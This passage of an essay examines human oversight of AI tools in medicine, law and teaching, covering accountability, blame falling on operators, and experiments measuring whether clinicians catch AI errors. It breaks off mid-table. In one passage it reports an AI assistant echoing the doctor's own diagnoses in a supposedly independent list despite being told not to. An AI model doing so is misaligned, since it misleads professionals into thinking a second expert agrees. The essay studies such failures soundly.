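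One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Less than five minutes before the crash, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle.

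French investigators found a combination of causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports emphasized the pilots. The rules for certifying autopilots also favored blaming the pilots, because they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the pilots were the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

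The pilots did make the fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to avoid it. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, so an inquiry that stops at the operator may leave the causes of the next accident in place.

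Whether a professional has become a moral crumple zone depends on how much control she had. The solicitors at Pinsent Masons could have looked up their statutory authorities, so the judge's criticism was fair. The reviewer who saved a false diabetes diagnosis controlled that step, but may have had no say in choosing a tool that generates fictitious hospitals.

Elish also describes a case where the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Investigators had months to trace the fault before the press covered the case, and the technicians could not have known about the overdoses. A doctor who signs a false note will find it harder to show that she could not have known, because the false sentence was on her screen.

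Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, thinks the problem begins earlier, when an institution decides to adopt a tool. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on the oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, but an agency can get around that restriction by having an official approve the result without scrutiny. Fourteen relied on human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

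Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. People follow wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which has kept more people in jail.

He then argues that the policies do harm, because a human's presence becomes the reason for approving a doubtful tool. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of being arrested again, was imperfect. It still allowed judges to consult the scores in sentencing, because they kept their discretion. The developer also admitted that the program could make mistakes and encouraged staff to override it. The court and the developer can then both blame the judge when a score is wrong. Britain exempts some AI scribes from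 device regulation partly on the same reasoning.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and to submit the justification for public review and approval. His evidence against human oversight comes largely from predictions that can't be checked when they are made, such as whether a defendant will offend again. Professionals can check many AI outputs, so his pessimism may not extend to them. He also reports an exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But his proposal doesn't depend on his pessimism, because a hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI scribe's mistakes ought to know whether they do.

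### Why one person should still answer

Clients need someone who must answer for errors, and this is a better defence of personal liability than the usual one, that it gives people a reason to check. The usual defence works only where more effort would find more errors. A patient with a false diagnosis in her record needs one person who has to explain it and correct it, even if that person did nothing wrong, and who cannot send her to a software company's help desk. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. In its main example, a researcher lets an agent handle her professional email. Approving every message would defeat the purpose, so she sets rules beforehand, specifies which messages the agent must refer to her, and inspects the results afterwards. If the agent still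 causes harm, she has to answer for it to the people affected, whether or not she was at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

Answering for a mistake is different from deserving blame for it. The urologist whose letter mentioned psychedelic mushrooms apologised and corrected it without knowing how the claim had got in. The patient was entitled to the apology and the correction, but that doesn't mean a regulator should discipline the urologist.

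The argument depends on the professional being able to take real precautions. A doctor who buys an AI scribe for her own practice can test it, choose the settings and stop using it. The Kaiser psychotherapist whose employer introduced one can correct his notes, but the employer controls most of the other precautions. By the same reasoning, the employer should answer to the patient as well.

Professionals have long answered for work they did not do. A doctor acts on a blood test without repeating it, and a barrister presents an engineering opinion she could not have reached herself. Both have good reason to rely on that work. Laboratories test themselves on samples whose contents are known, and their staff answer for the results. An expert witness owes a duty to the court and faces cross-examination. In each case, a competent person has checked the work or will question it, and someone besides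 the professional can be held responsible.

Many AI tools have few of these safeguards. A regulator may never have reviewed an AI scribe, and the scribe's user agreement may shift liability to the doctor. A hospital can partly make up for this through local validation, which means testing the tool on its own cases before and during use. A doctor who relies on a scribe that her hospital tests regularly is much like one who relies on a laboratory. Without such testing, the comparison does little to justify her reliance.

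### How far AI resembles a junior colleague

Lawyers and doctors often compare using AI to supervising a trainee, and the two are alike in some ways. A law partner tells a trainee what to do, warns of likely pitfalls, reads the most important parts of the work and signs the result. The partner misses some of the trainee's errors but is still responsible for them. A partner can supervise software in roughly the same way.

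The comparison between an AI agent and a junior lawyer is weaker when it comes to how much work the partner can safely leave unread. Baum and colleagues point out that delegation between people relies on shared understanding, which a junior picks up from training and from working alongside others. A partner can ask a trainee whether she sees why a clause matters, judge from her answer how far to trust her, and correct her if she doesn't. An AI agent hasn't learned the job in this way. It will answer the same question, probably very well, but the conversation may not change how it handles the next contract.

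A trainee also has a career to lose, and will often admit that she couldn't find an authority rather than make one up. She works slowly enough for the partner to more or less keep up, while software can draft a thousand letters in an afternoon.

Correcting a trainee also helps teach someone who may become a partner. If a firm gives her work to software, it saves the cost of supervising her but loses the work through which its future checkers would have learned to check. Bainbridge had the same worry about the next generation of industrial operators.

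A law firm partner answers for a trainee's work, which is a good reason for her to answer for AI output too. But she takes a bigger risk if she reads AI output as lightly as she would a trusted trainee's work.

### What a checker needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out what has to be in place before human oversight can work. Their preprint came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. An overseer must first be able to get the relevant information, notice the signs of a problem and interpret them correctly. She must then be able to act, which takes authority, skill and willingness, and the action must be feasible in the time and at the cost available. In plainer terms, a professional who checks AI output needs four things:

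- Access to the relevant information. A lawyer checking a citation has the law report. A doctor checking a scribe's note often no longer has the recording.
- Power to change the outcome. A teacher who disagrees with a piece of marking software needs permission to change the mark. She also needs the skill to know what the mark should be, and skill can fade, as Gaube and colleagues note with reference to a study of colonoscopy.
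- Time and attention. A clinician with a full waiting room may have the information and the authority and still not read the note.
- A motive to use them. Professional pride and liability both help. Productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly work against them.

Failing to meet any one of these conditions can make the check worthless. An employer controls most of them, since it buys the software, grants the authority and sets the timetable. Liability mainly affects the professional's motive to check the work properly.

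The framework also divides oversight among several people. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a safety officer looks for patterns across many reports, and a committee can restrict the tool to certain patients. Somebody has to assign these jobs clearly. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they saw a risk that each would leave the work to the other. They tested whether the framework was practical on four such cases, but did not measure whether organisations that meet its conditions let fewer errors through.

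*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, February 2026) shows how software design can affect the motive. In the experiment, 274 people recruited online oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone got into difficulty, and had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the final round every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced a failure. They then rated how responsible they felt.

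Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and also felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. Among the others, having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. The single-action group made the best decisions and was the only group whose accuracy improved, so the software made the drone safer only when it left people nothing to decide. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change, so participants who felt less responsible did not assign more responsibility to the people who built the system.

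The participants were not professionals and had nothing real at stake. The study also measured how responsible they felt, not how much others would blame them. A court would hold a doctor responsible for a note regardless of how she felt about it. The result still matters because someone who doesn't feel responsible has less reason to check carefully.

Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering choices in name only. Participants who were offered only one action could always reject it, but they did so in just 22 of about 700 decisions, probably because rejecting it did not help the drone. A clinician who may reject an AI-written note but has no time to write another has much the same choice.

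### Error rates and reading time

A made-up example shows how the quality of a tool and the time for checking interact. Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 documents and 10% of them contain one error each. A reviewer reads them all and catches 80% of the errors, so 20 get through. The table compares this with two other cases. In the first, the tool improves until only 2% of its documents contain an error, but the reviewer, who now seldom finds anything, is less vigilant and catches only 30% of the errors. In the second, the tool stays the same but the reviewer has time to read only a quarter of the documents, picked at random.

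| Illustrative case | Errors in 1,000 documents | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, all documents read, 80% caught | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Better tool, all documents read, 30% caught | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Original tool, a quarter of documents read, 80% caught | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The number of errors that get through is the number of documents × the error rate × (1 − the share of documents read × the share of errors caught in those documents). In the third case, this is 1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.80) = 80.

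The better tool is worth having because clients receive 14 errors instead of 20, even though the reviewer has become much worse at catching them. But the tool makes 80% fewer errors, while clients receive only 30% fewer. A smaller improvement in the tool could leave clients worse off. If its error rate fell only to 5% and the reviewer still caught just 30% of errors, 35 would reach clients, compared with the original 20. With a reviewer this inattentive, clients benefit only if the tool's error rate falls below about 2.9%.

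The reviewer's work also becomes less rewarding. She used to find one error per 12 or 13 documents, and now finds one per 167. She may also do harm, because reviewers sometimes change things that were right. If she wrongly alters 1% of the 980 correct documents, she adds about ten errors and removes six. A manager might reasonably stop asking her to read everything, but only after finding out how serious the remaining errors are, since one missing "not" before "have epilepsy" matters more than twenty misspelt names.

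Cutting the reading time does far more damage in this example than the loss of vigilance. Four times as many errors get through, and 75 of the 80 are in documents that nobody opened, so even a perfect reviewer would miss them. She could instead skim all 1,000 documents, which would be better if she caught more than 20% of the errors. Or she could read the 250 documents that seem most likely to contain errors. If those contained 60 of the 100 errors, she would catch 48 and miss 52. A partner can often guess where a trainee will have gone wrong, but this is much harder with software whose abilities are jagged.

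It is fair to hold the reviewer responsible for the five errors that she read and missed. If she signed all 1,000 documents as checked, she should also answer for that false statement. But whoever gave her 1,000 documents and only enough time to read 250 had the best opportunity to prevent the other 75 errors, by allowing more time, adding reviewers or sending out fewer documents.

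## Experiments on whether experts catch AI errors

Hospitals and law firms rarely know what share of AI errors their staff catch, because nobody has a full list of the errors. Researchers can measure this share in an experiment, where they do have a full list. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that human review of AI output depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they aren't always.

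### Advice with planted errors

Training is an obvious remedy for over-reliance on AI, so researchers in Lahore tested doctors who had already been trained. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports their randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

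Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, called vignettes. They could use their usual reference sources and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors got the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three doctors who did not know which recommendations each participant had received then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

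Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. Doctors given flawed advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those given sound advice.

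These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points per case. The drop was probably larger for the doctors who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The Lahore trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. Incorrect AI advice lowered their accuracy below its unaided level. Every participant in the Lahore trial had taken the 20-hour training course, so the trial also can't show whether the course helped, only that it was not enough.

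Radiologists did much worse in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

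Experts in such experiments would sometimes have made the same mistake without the AI's advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happened. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some consultations. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't.

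Hard cases evidently mislead doctors and software in similar ways. The display may account for the remaining 17 points, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the study was small. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its author affiliations. The comparison is still a useful check on other experiments, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong answer may have reached it independently.

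### Counting corrected and spoiled answers

In the Lahore trial's flawed group, half the advice was deliberately wrong. A tool that is usually right will also correct some of the doctor's own mistakes, so a fair test has to count both the mistakes the tool causes and the ones it corrects.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) at the German Cancer Research Center tested whether doctors catch AI errors. They built CORA, which searches guidelines and textbooks on skin disease, answers a question and cites the passages it used. In their experiment it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and cited passages, rated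 whether each passage supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their own. The researchers did not plant any errors in CORA's output.

Across 736 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 |
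| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

With CORA's help, participants changed 110 of 736 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, or nearly five corrections for every new error. The net gain was 11.8 percentage points ((110 − 23) ÷ 736). No group got a second attempt without CORA, so some of the gain may come from thinking twice.

A net gain from using a tool doesn't show whether doctors would notice its mistakes, because if the tool is nearly always right, even doctors who accept everything it suggests will improve. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two further measures, from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues, that count only the cases where either the doctor or the tool was right and the other was wrong.

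Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often the doctors switched to CORA's answer when they were first wrong and CORA was right. They did so in 110 of 171 cases, or 64.3%. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they kept their own answer when they were first right and CORA was wrong. They did so in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6%. Someone who always follows the software has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. The doctors were clearly better than either extreme at telling good advice from bad.

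But the doctors rejected 61 right answers from CORA that would have corrected their own, and gave up only 17 right answers of their own for CORA's wrong ones. (The other six spoiled answers must come from questions that the doctor and CORA had both answered correctly, so the doctor wasn't following bad advice.) Telling doctors to trust CORA less could therefore easily make their answers worse. Over-reliance may still be the more serious problem if accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones.

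RAIR and RSR also make it possible to estimate how accurate a tool has to be before it helps. Let *a* be the share of questions a doctor gets right alone and *p* the share the tool gets right, and assume that their mistakes fall independently. Then:

Net gain = RAIR × (1 − *a*) × *p* − (1 − RSR) × *a* × (1 − *p*)

The first part is the share of answers that the tool's right advice corrects, and the second is the share that its wrong advice spoils. With the rates in this study and doctors who are right 70.8% of the time, the two parts are equal when the tool is right about 57% of the time, and a worse tool would lower the doctors' accuracy. A specialist who is right 90% of the time alone, and responds to advice in the same way, would need a tool that is right about 83% of the time to avoid becoming less accurate. Doctors would probably respond differently to a very bad tool, so these figures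 are only illustrative. But they show why the same software can improve a trainee's accuracy while lowering a consultant's.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures of this kind often fail to capture when AI is and isn't useful to a clinician. If a suggestion prompts a doctor to order a test that rules out a dangerous illness, but her leading diagnosis stays the same, neither RAIR nor RSR would reflect the benefit. The measures suit the narrower question of whether she can tell right answers from wrong ones.

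### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Developers often add citations so that users can check an answer. Chanda and colleagues compared how doctors behaved when they judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer with how they behaved when they judged that none did.

| | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
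| Kept her own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

In 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, the doctors gave up their own correct one. They nearly always resisted wrong answers that had no such citation.

The doctors' trust was generally reasonable. Among the 144 disagreements where a doctor saw a supporting citation and one side was right, CORA was right in 121, or 84%. But a cited passage can concern the right disease and the right drug and still lack the fact that settles the question, and the doctors could not reliably tell such passages from ones that contained it. Chanda and colleagues also cite research in which people without medical training trusted AI answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones.

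The subgroups are small, so the percentages are imprecise. The confidence interval is 17.2% to 52.6% for the 34.8% figure and 79.2% to 100% for the 92.0% figure. These ranges are far apart, so the difference is very likely real, but its cause is less clear. The doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and someone who already half believes an answer may rate its citation more generously. The researchers did not control which answers had convincing citations. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the effect of the citations from that of existing belief. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic.

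The doctors also had less information than they would in a clinic. The researchers asked them not to consult colleagues or textbooks, and hid the names of the guidelines and books that CORA quoted. The doctors could read only the passages CORA had picked, in which the same underlying model had highlighted the relevant sentences. They could not verify CORA's answers this way, because verification needs a source independent of the tool. A doctor who opened the whole guideline might have found a sentence that contradicted CORA's answer, though this would have taken longer. Hiding the names may also have made the doctors more sceptical than usual, since a well-known guideline carries authority.

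### Warnings and explanations

A warning could show a doctor which answers to check most carefully. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second Lahore trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors worked through six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again put serious errors into three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a coloured traffic light. The score was an average from three AI models from different families.

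Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The warnings probably helped, but the benefit could be small. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because the benchmark figure is the same for every case and so doesn't help a doctor decide which recommendation to doubt.

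A traffic light's reliability depends on the models behind it. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and other models have a fair chance of spotting an error that no model made. But models may share the mistakes they make on their own, particularly on hard cases, so the light could show green for a wrong answer. A doctor who had come to rely on the light would have less reason to read that answer closely.

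Another common remedy is to have the model explain its reasoning, so that a doctor can, in principle, find the step where it went wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and a short description. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

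Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Neither a single diagnosis nor a list of five made a statistically significant difference. But the radiologists who saw the reasoning also got better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it listed five, the first was correct in 65%.

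Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the advice's format from the effect of its correctness. In a statistical model that accounted for whether the advice was correct, step-by-step reasoning still performed better than the other formats. When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning, although this also removed the cases where AI made the most difference.

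When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its faulty step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for those who saw a faulty explanation in the shortest format. So there is little sign that the reasoning helped them spot mistakes. Its main advantage may have been making GPT-4 more accurate.

The list of five produced much more agreement with wrong advice, 80.0% when the explanation was also wrong and 63.3% when the explanation was right. This is surprising because doctors normally list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. A list of plausible alternatives may give the impression that someone has already considered the other options. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and the ones in its lists may have been harder to spot.

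Earlier studies also give little reason to rely on explanations. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate in a 2023 vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. They also describe a study in which explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

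### Deciding before seeing the advice

If doctors lean towards the first answer they see, they could write down their own before looking at the software's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. The 70 American doctors in the trial, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a customised version of GPT-4.

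In the first-opinion group, doctors gave the AI the case and read its analysis before writing their own. In the second-opinion group, doctors first wrote their answers using ordinary reference sources. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise their answers afterwards. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticising each one.

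Doctors scored 75% with ordinary sources, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 85% with AI as a first opinion. The three-point difference between the two AI groups could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher than the second-opinion group. Doctors who decided before seeing the AI's opinion were therefore not measurably more accurate than those who saw it first, and may have been less accurate.

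One reason may be that the AI copied the doctors. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases and found that all three of a doctor's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 3% of first-opinion cases and 48% of second-opinion cases. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the AI to disregard what the doctor had written. A doctor who reads such a list may think a second expert agrees with her. The simplest precaution is to give the AI the case without her diagnoses.

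The trial provides less evidence about catching errors than about overall accuracy, because the researchers planted no errors. After doctors in the second-opinion group consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. One doctor in the first-opinion group noticed that the AI had wrongly said a patient had a fever. The vignette gave a temperature of 99.6°F, which is below the usual threshold. When the doctor corrected the AI, it immediately agreed.

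Deciding first also leaves a record. Chanda and colleagues could count spoiled answers only because each doctor had committed to an answer beforehand. A hospital that did the same for a sample of its cases could calculate its own net gain, RAIR and RSR, if it later established the right answers. But deciding first does not fully protect doctors from bad advice. The doctors in the CORA study all wrote an answer first and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

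### Working against the clock

Most of these experiments gave participants enough time to think, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, added time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In each round they did half the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI's estimates were very accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

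AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The time limit added 1.7 points to their error without AI, but only 0.5 points with it.

The results look worse at the 25% cut-off, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one common test. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had disagreed with the AI about which side of the cut-off a sample fell on switched to the AI's side. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. A tool can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still introduce more mistakes than it corrects at a critical cut-off. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation between two looks at the same image.

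The 38 spoiled estimates are about 7% of the total, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found across several medical fields. The rate was 19 in 280 both with and without the countdown. But the spoiled estimates were further from the truth with the countdown, off by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that this is because the experts relied more on the AI. They measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

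People who give the AI's estimate a weight of about a half can be misled without accepting it. An expert who would have said 20% sees an AI estimate of 32%, averages the two and writes 26%. She has used her own judgement and disagreed with the software, but her estimate has still crossed the line. When the AI's estimate was poor, the experts still moved towards it, but by less. Those with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less.

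A ten-second countdown only crudely imitates the time pressure in a busy laboratory. Pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, and they can choose which ones to hurry. Under real pressure they might also skip judging the case without AI, which this experiment did not allow.

### When AI alone does better

In several experiments the AI scored higher by itself than the doctors who used it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared 50 doctors, some with access to a language model and some without. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

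Everett and colleagues designed their system in response to that result and used the same vignettes. Their doctors gained much more from AI, but neither group that used it differed significantly from the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

The CORA study shows how this can happen. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), while the doctors' final answers were right in 608. The doctors gained 31 correct answers by rejecting CORA's wrong advice and lost 61 by rejecting its right advice. They lost another six by changing correct answers that matched CORA's. To beat the software, they would have had to be right more often than wrong when they overruled it.

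According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argues more generally that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also tends to beat people and AI together. The essay suggests that doctors who oversee AI may make care worse in some areas. Reviews published in 2026 support a more limited claim. Bokov and colleagues report that clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians without one, but that the effect varies widely and many of the studies have a risk of bias.

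These results undermine the assumption that adding a doctor to a good tool always makes it safer. A hospital that describes its doctors as a safeguard should know in which cases they overrule the software and how often they are right to. If doctors improve on the software only for certain patients, the hospital could direct their time to those patients.

But the experiments do not show that hospitals could do without doctors. A vignette supplies the history, examination findings and test results that a doctor has to collect in practice, and somebody has already decided which details matter. Everett and colleagues add that language models were trained on many similar texts, which may give them an advantage they would lack with real patients. Vignettes also can't test whether a doctor notices that a note describes an illness her patient doesn't have. The case for making one person answerable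 to the patient does not depend on that person being more accurate than the software.

### How far the results apply to real work

These experiments often use unrealistic error rates. Half of the advice given to the flawed group in the first Lahore trial was wrong, as were 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment. CORA, whose errors were not planted, was wrong about 12.5% of the time. A higher error rate increases the total harm. It could also make checking look more effective than it is, because reviewers tend to be less vigilant when a tool seldom makes mistakes. Planted errors could make checking look less effective if researchers choose more convincing ones than a model would make. The Lahore trial is therefore good evidence that trained doctors can be misled, but the size of its effect is a poor guide to what happens in a hospital.

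Developers have also improved considerably on GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-4 Scout since the experiments that tested them. In a separate test of models without any doctors, Chanda and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 93.0% of their multiple-choice questions correctly when it could search the medical texts. Newer models probably lead people to fewer wrong answers because they give less bad advice. But people won't necessarily be better at spotting the bad advice that remains, and they could be worse because they will have fewer examples to learn from.

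The participants' mistakes also could not harm a patient or lead a regulator to ask why they had signed off, which might have made them less careful than usual. Having no patients waiting and a single clear task might have had the opposite effect. They were volunteers, and in Everett and colleagues' trial 91% were already open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning before they tried the system. Only research in working clinics, such as a trial in Kenya, can show the combined effect of these influences.

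The participants all worked in health care, so their results apply to lawyers and teachers only by analogy. For lawyers, the CORA study is probably the closest match, because a passage about the right disease that doesn't settle the question is much like a real case on the right topic that doesn't support the argument. If lawyers respond as the doctors did, such a case could make them less likely to trust their own correct view of the law. Lawyers can check more thoroughly than the doctors could, because they can read the whole judgment, but confirming that the case exists is not enough.

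The pathology experiment is the nearest match for teachers, because a mark is also a number estimated by judgement. Suppose a teacher would give an essay 56, the software proposes 68 and a grade boundary lies at 60. If she gives the software's mark the same weight as her own, she will enter 62 and the essay will get the higher grade. Rosbach and colleagues cite a related study in which people predicted students' performance with help from AI. Those who had less time found it harder to move away from the AI's prediction, and those who knew more about the task found it easier. However, marking differs from predicting performance, and a teacher who has just read the essay has better grounds for disagreeing.

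A school can reduce this risk simply by hiding the software's mark until the teacher has entered her own, although she then saves no time on the marking itself. The school would also learn how often the two marks differ, and could ask a second teacher to read those essays without seeing either mark.

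## Trials in working clinics and classrooms

One of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' health took place in Kenya, where clinical officers provide much of the primary care. These officers hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It included 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network.

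Every officer typed notes into the same electronic record system. For 52 officers chosen at random, a tool called AI Consult sent the notes to GPT-4o during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice on diagnosis and treatment. The advice appeared without the officers asking for it, and they could ignore it. The other 51 officers worked without the tool.

Between April and July 2025, 9,691 patients joined the trial. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of Kenyan family doctors then decided which problems counted as treatment failures, such as a return visit for the same symptoms, a need for emergency care or an inappropriate drug. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group.

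### Why the adjusted result points the other way

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI, but the main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic each patient attended and the officer they saw, leaned towards AI. It gave an odds ratio of 0.77, which means the estimated odds of failure (the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not) were 23% lower with AI.

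The adjustment matters because the two groups mostly attended different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the comparison group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the comparison group's. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to get worse whoever treated them, the AI group's raw failure rate would be misleadingly high.

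| Invented example | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
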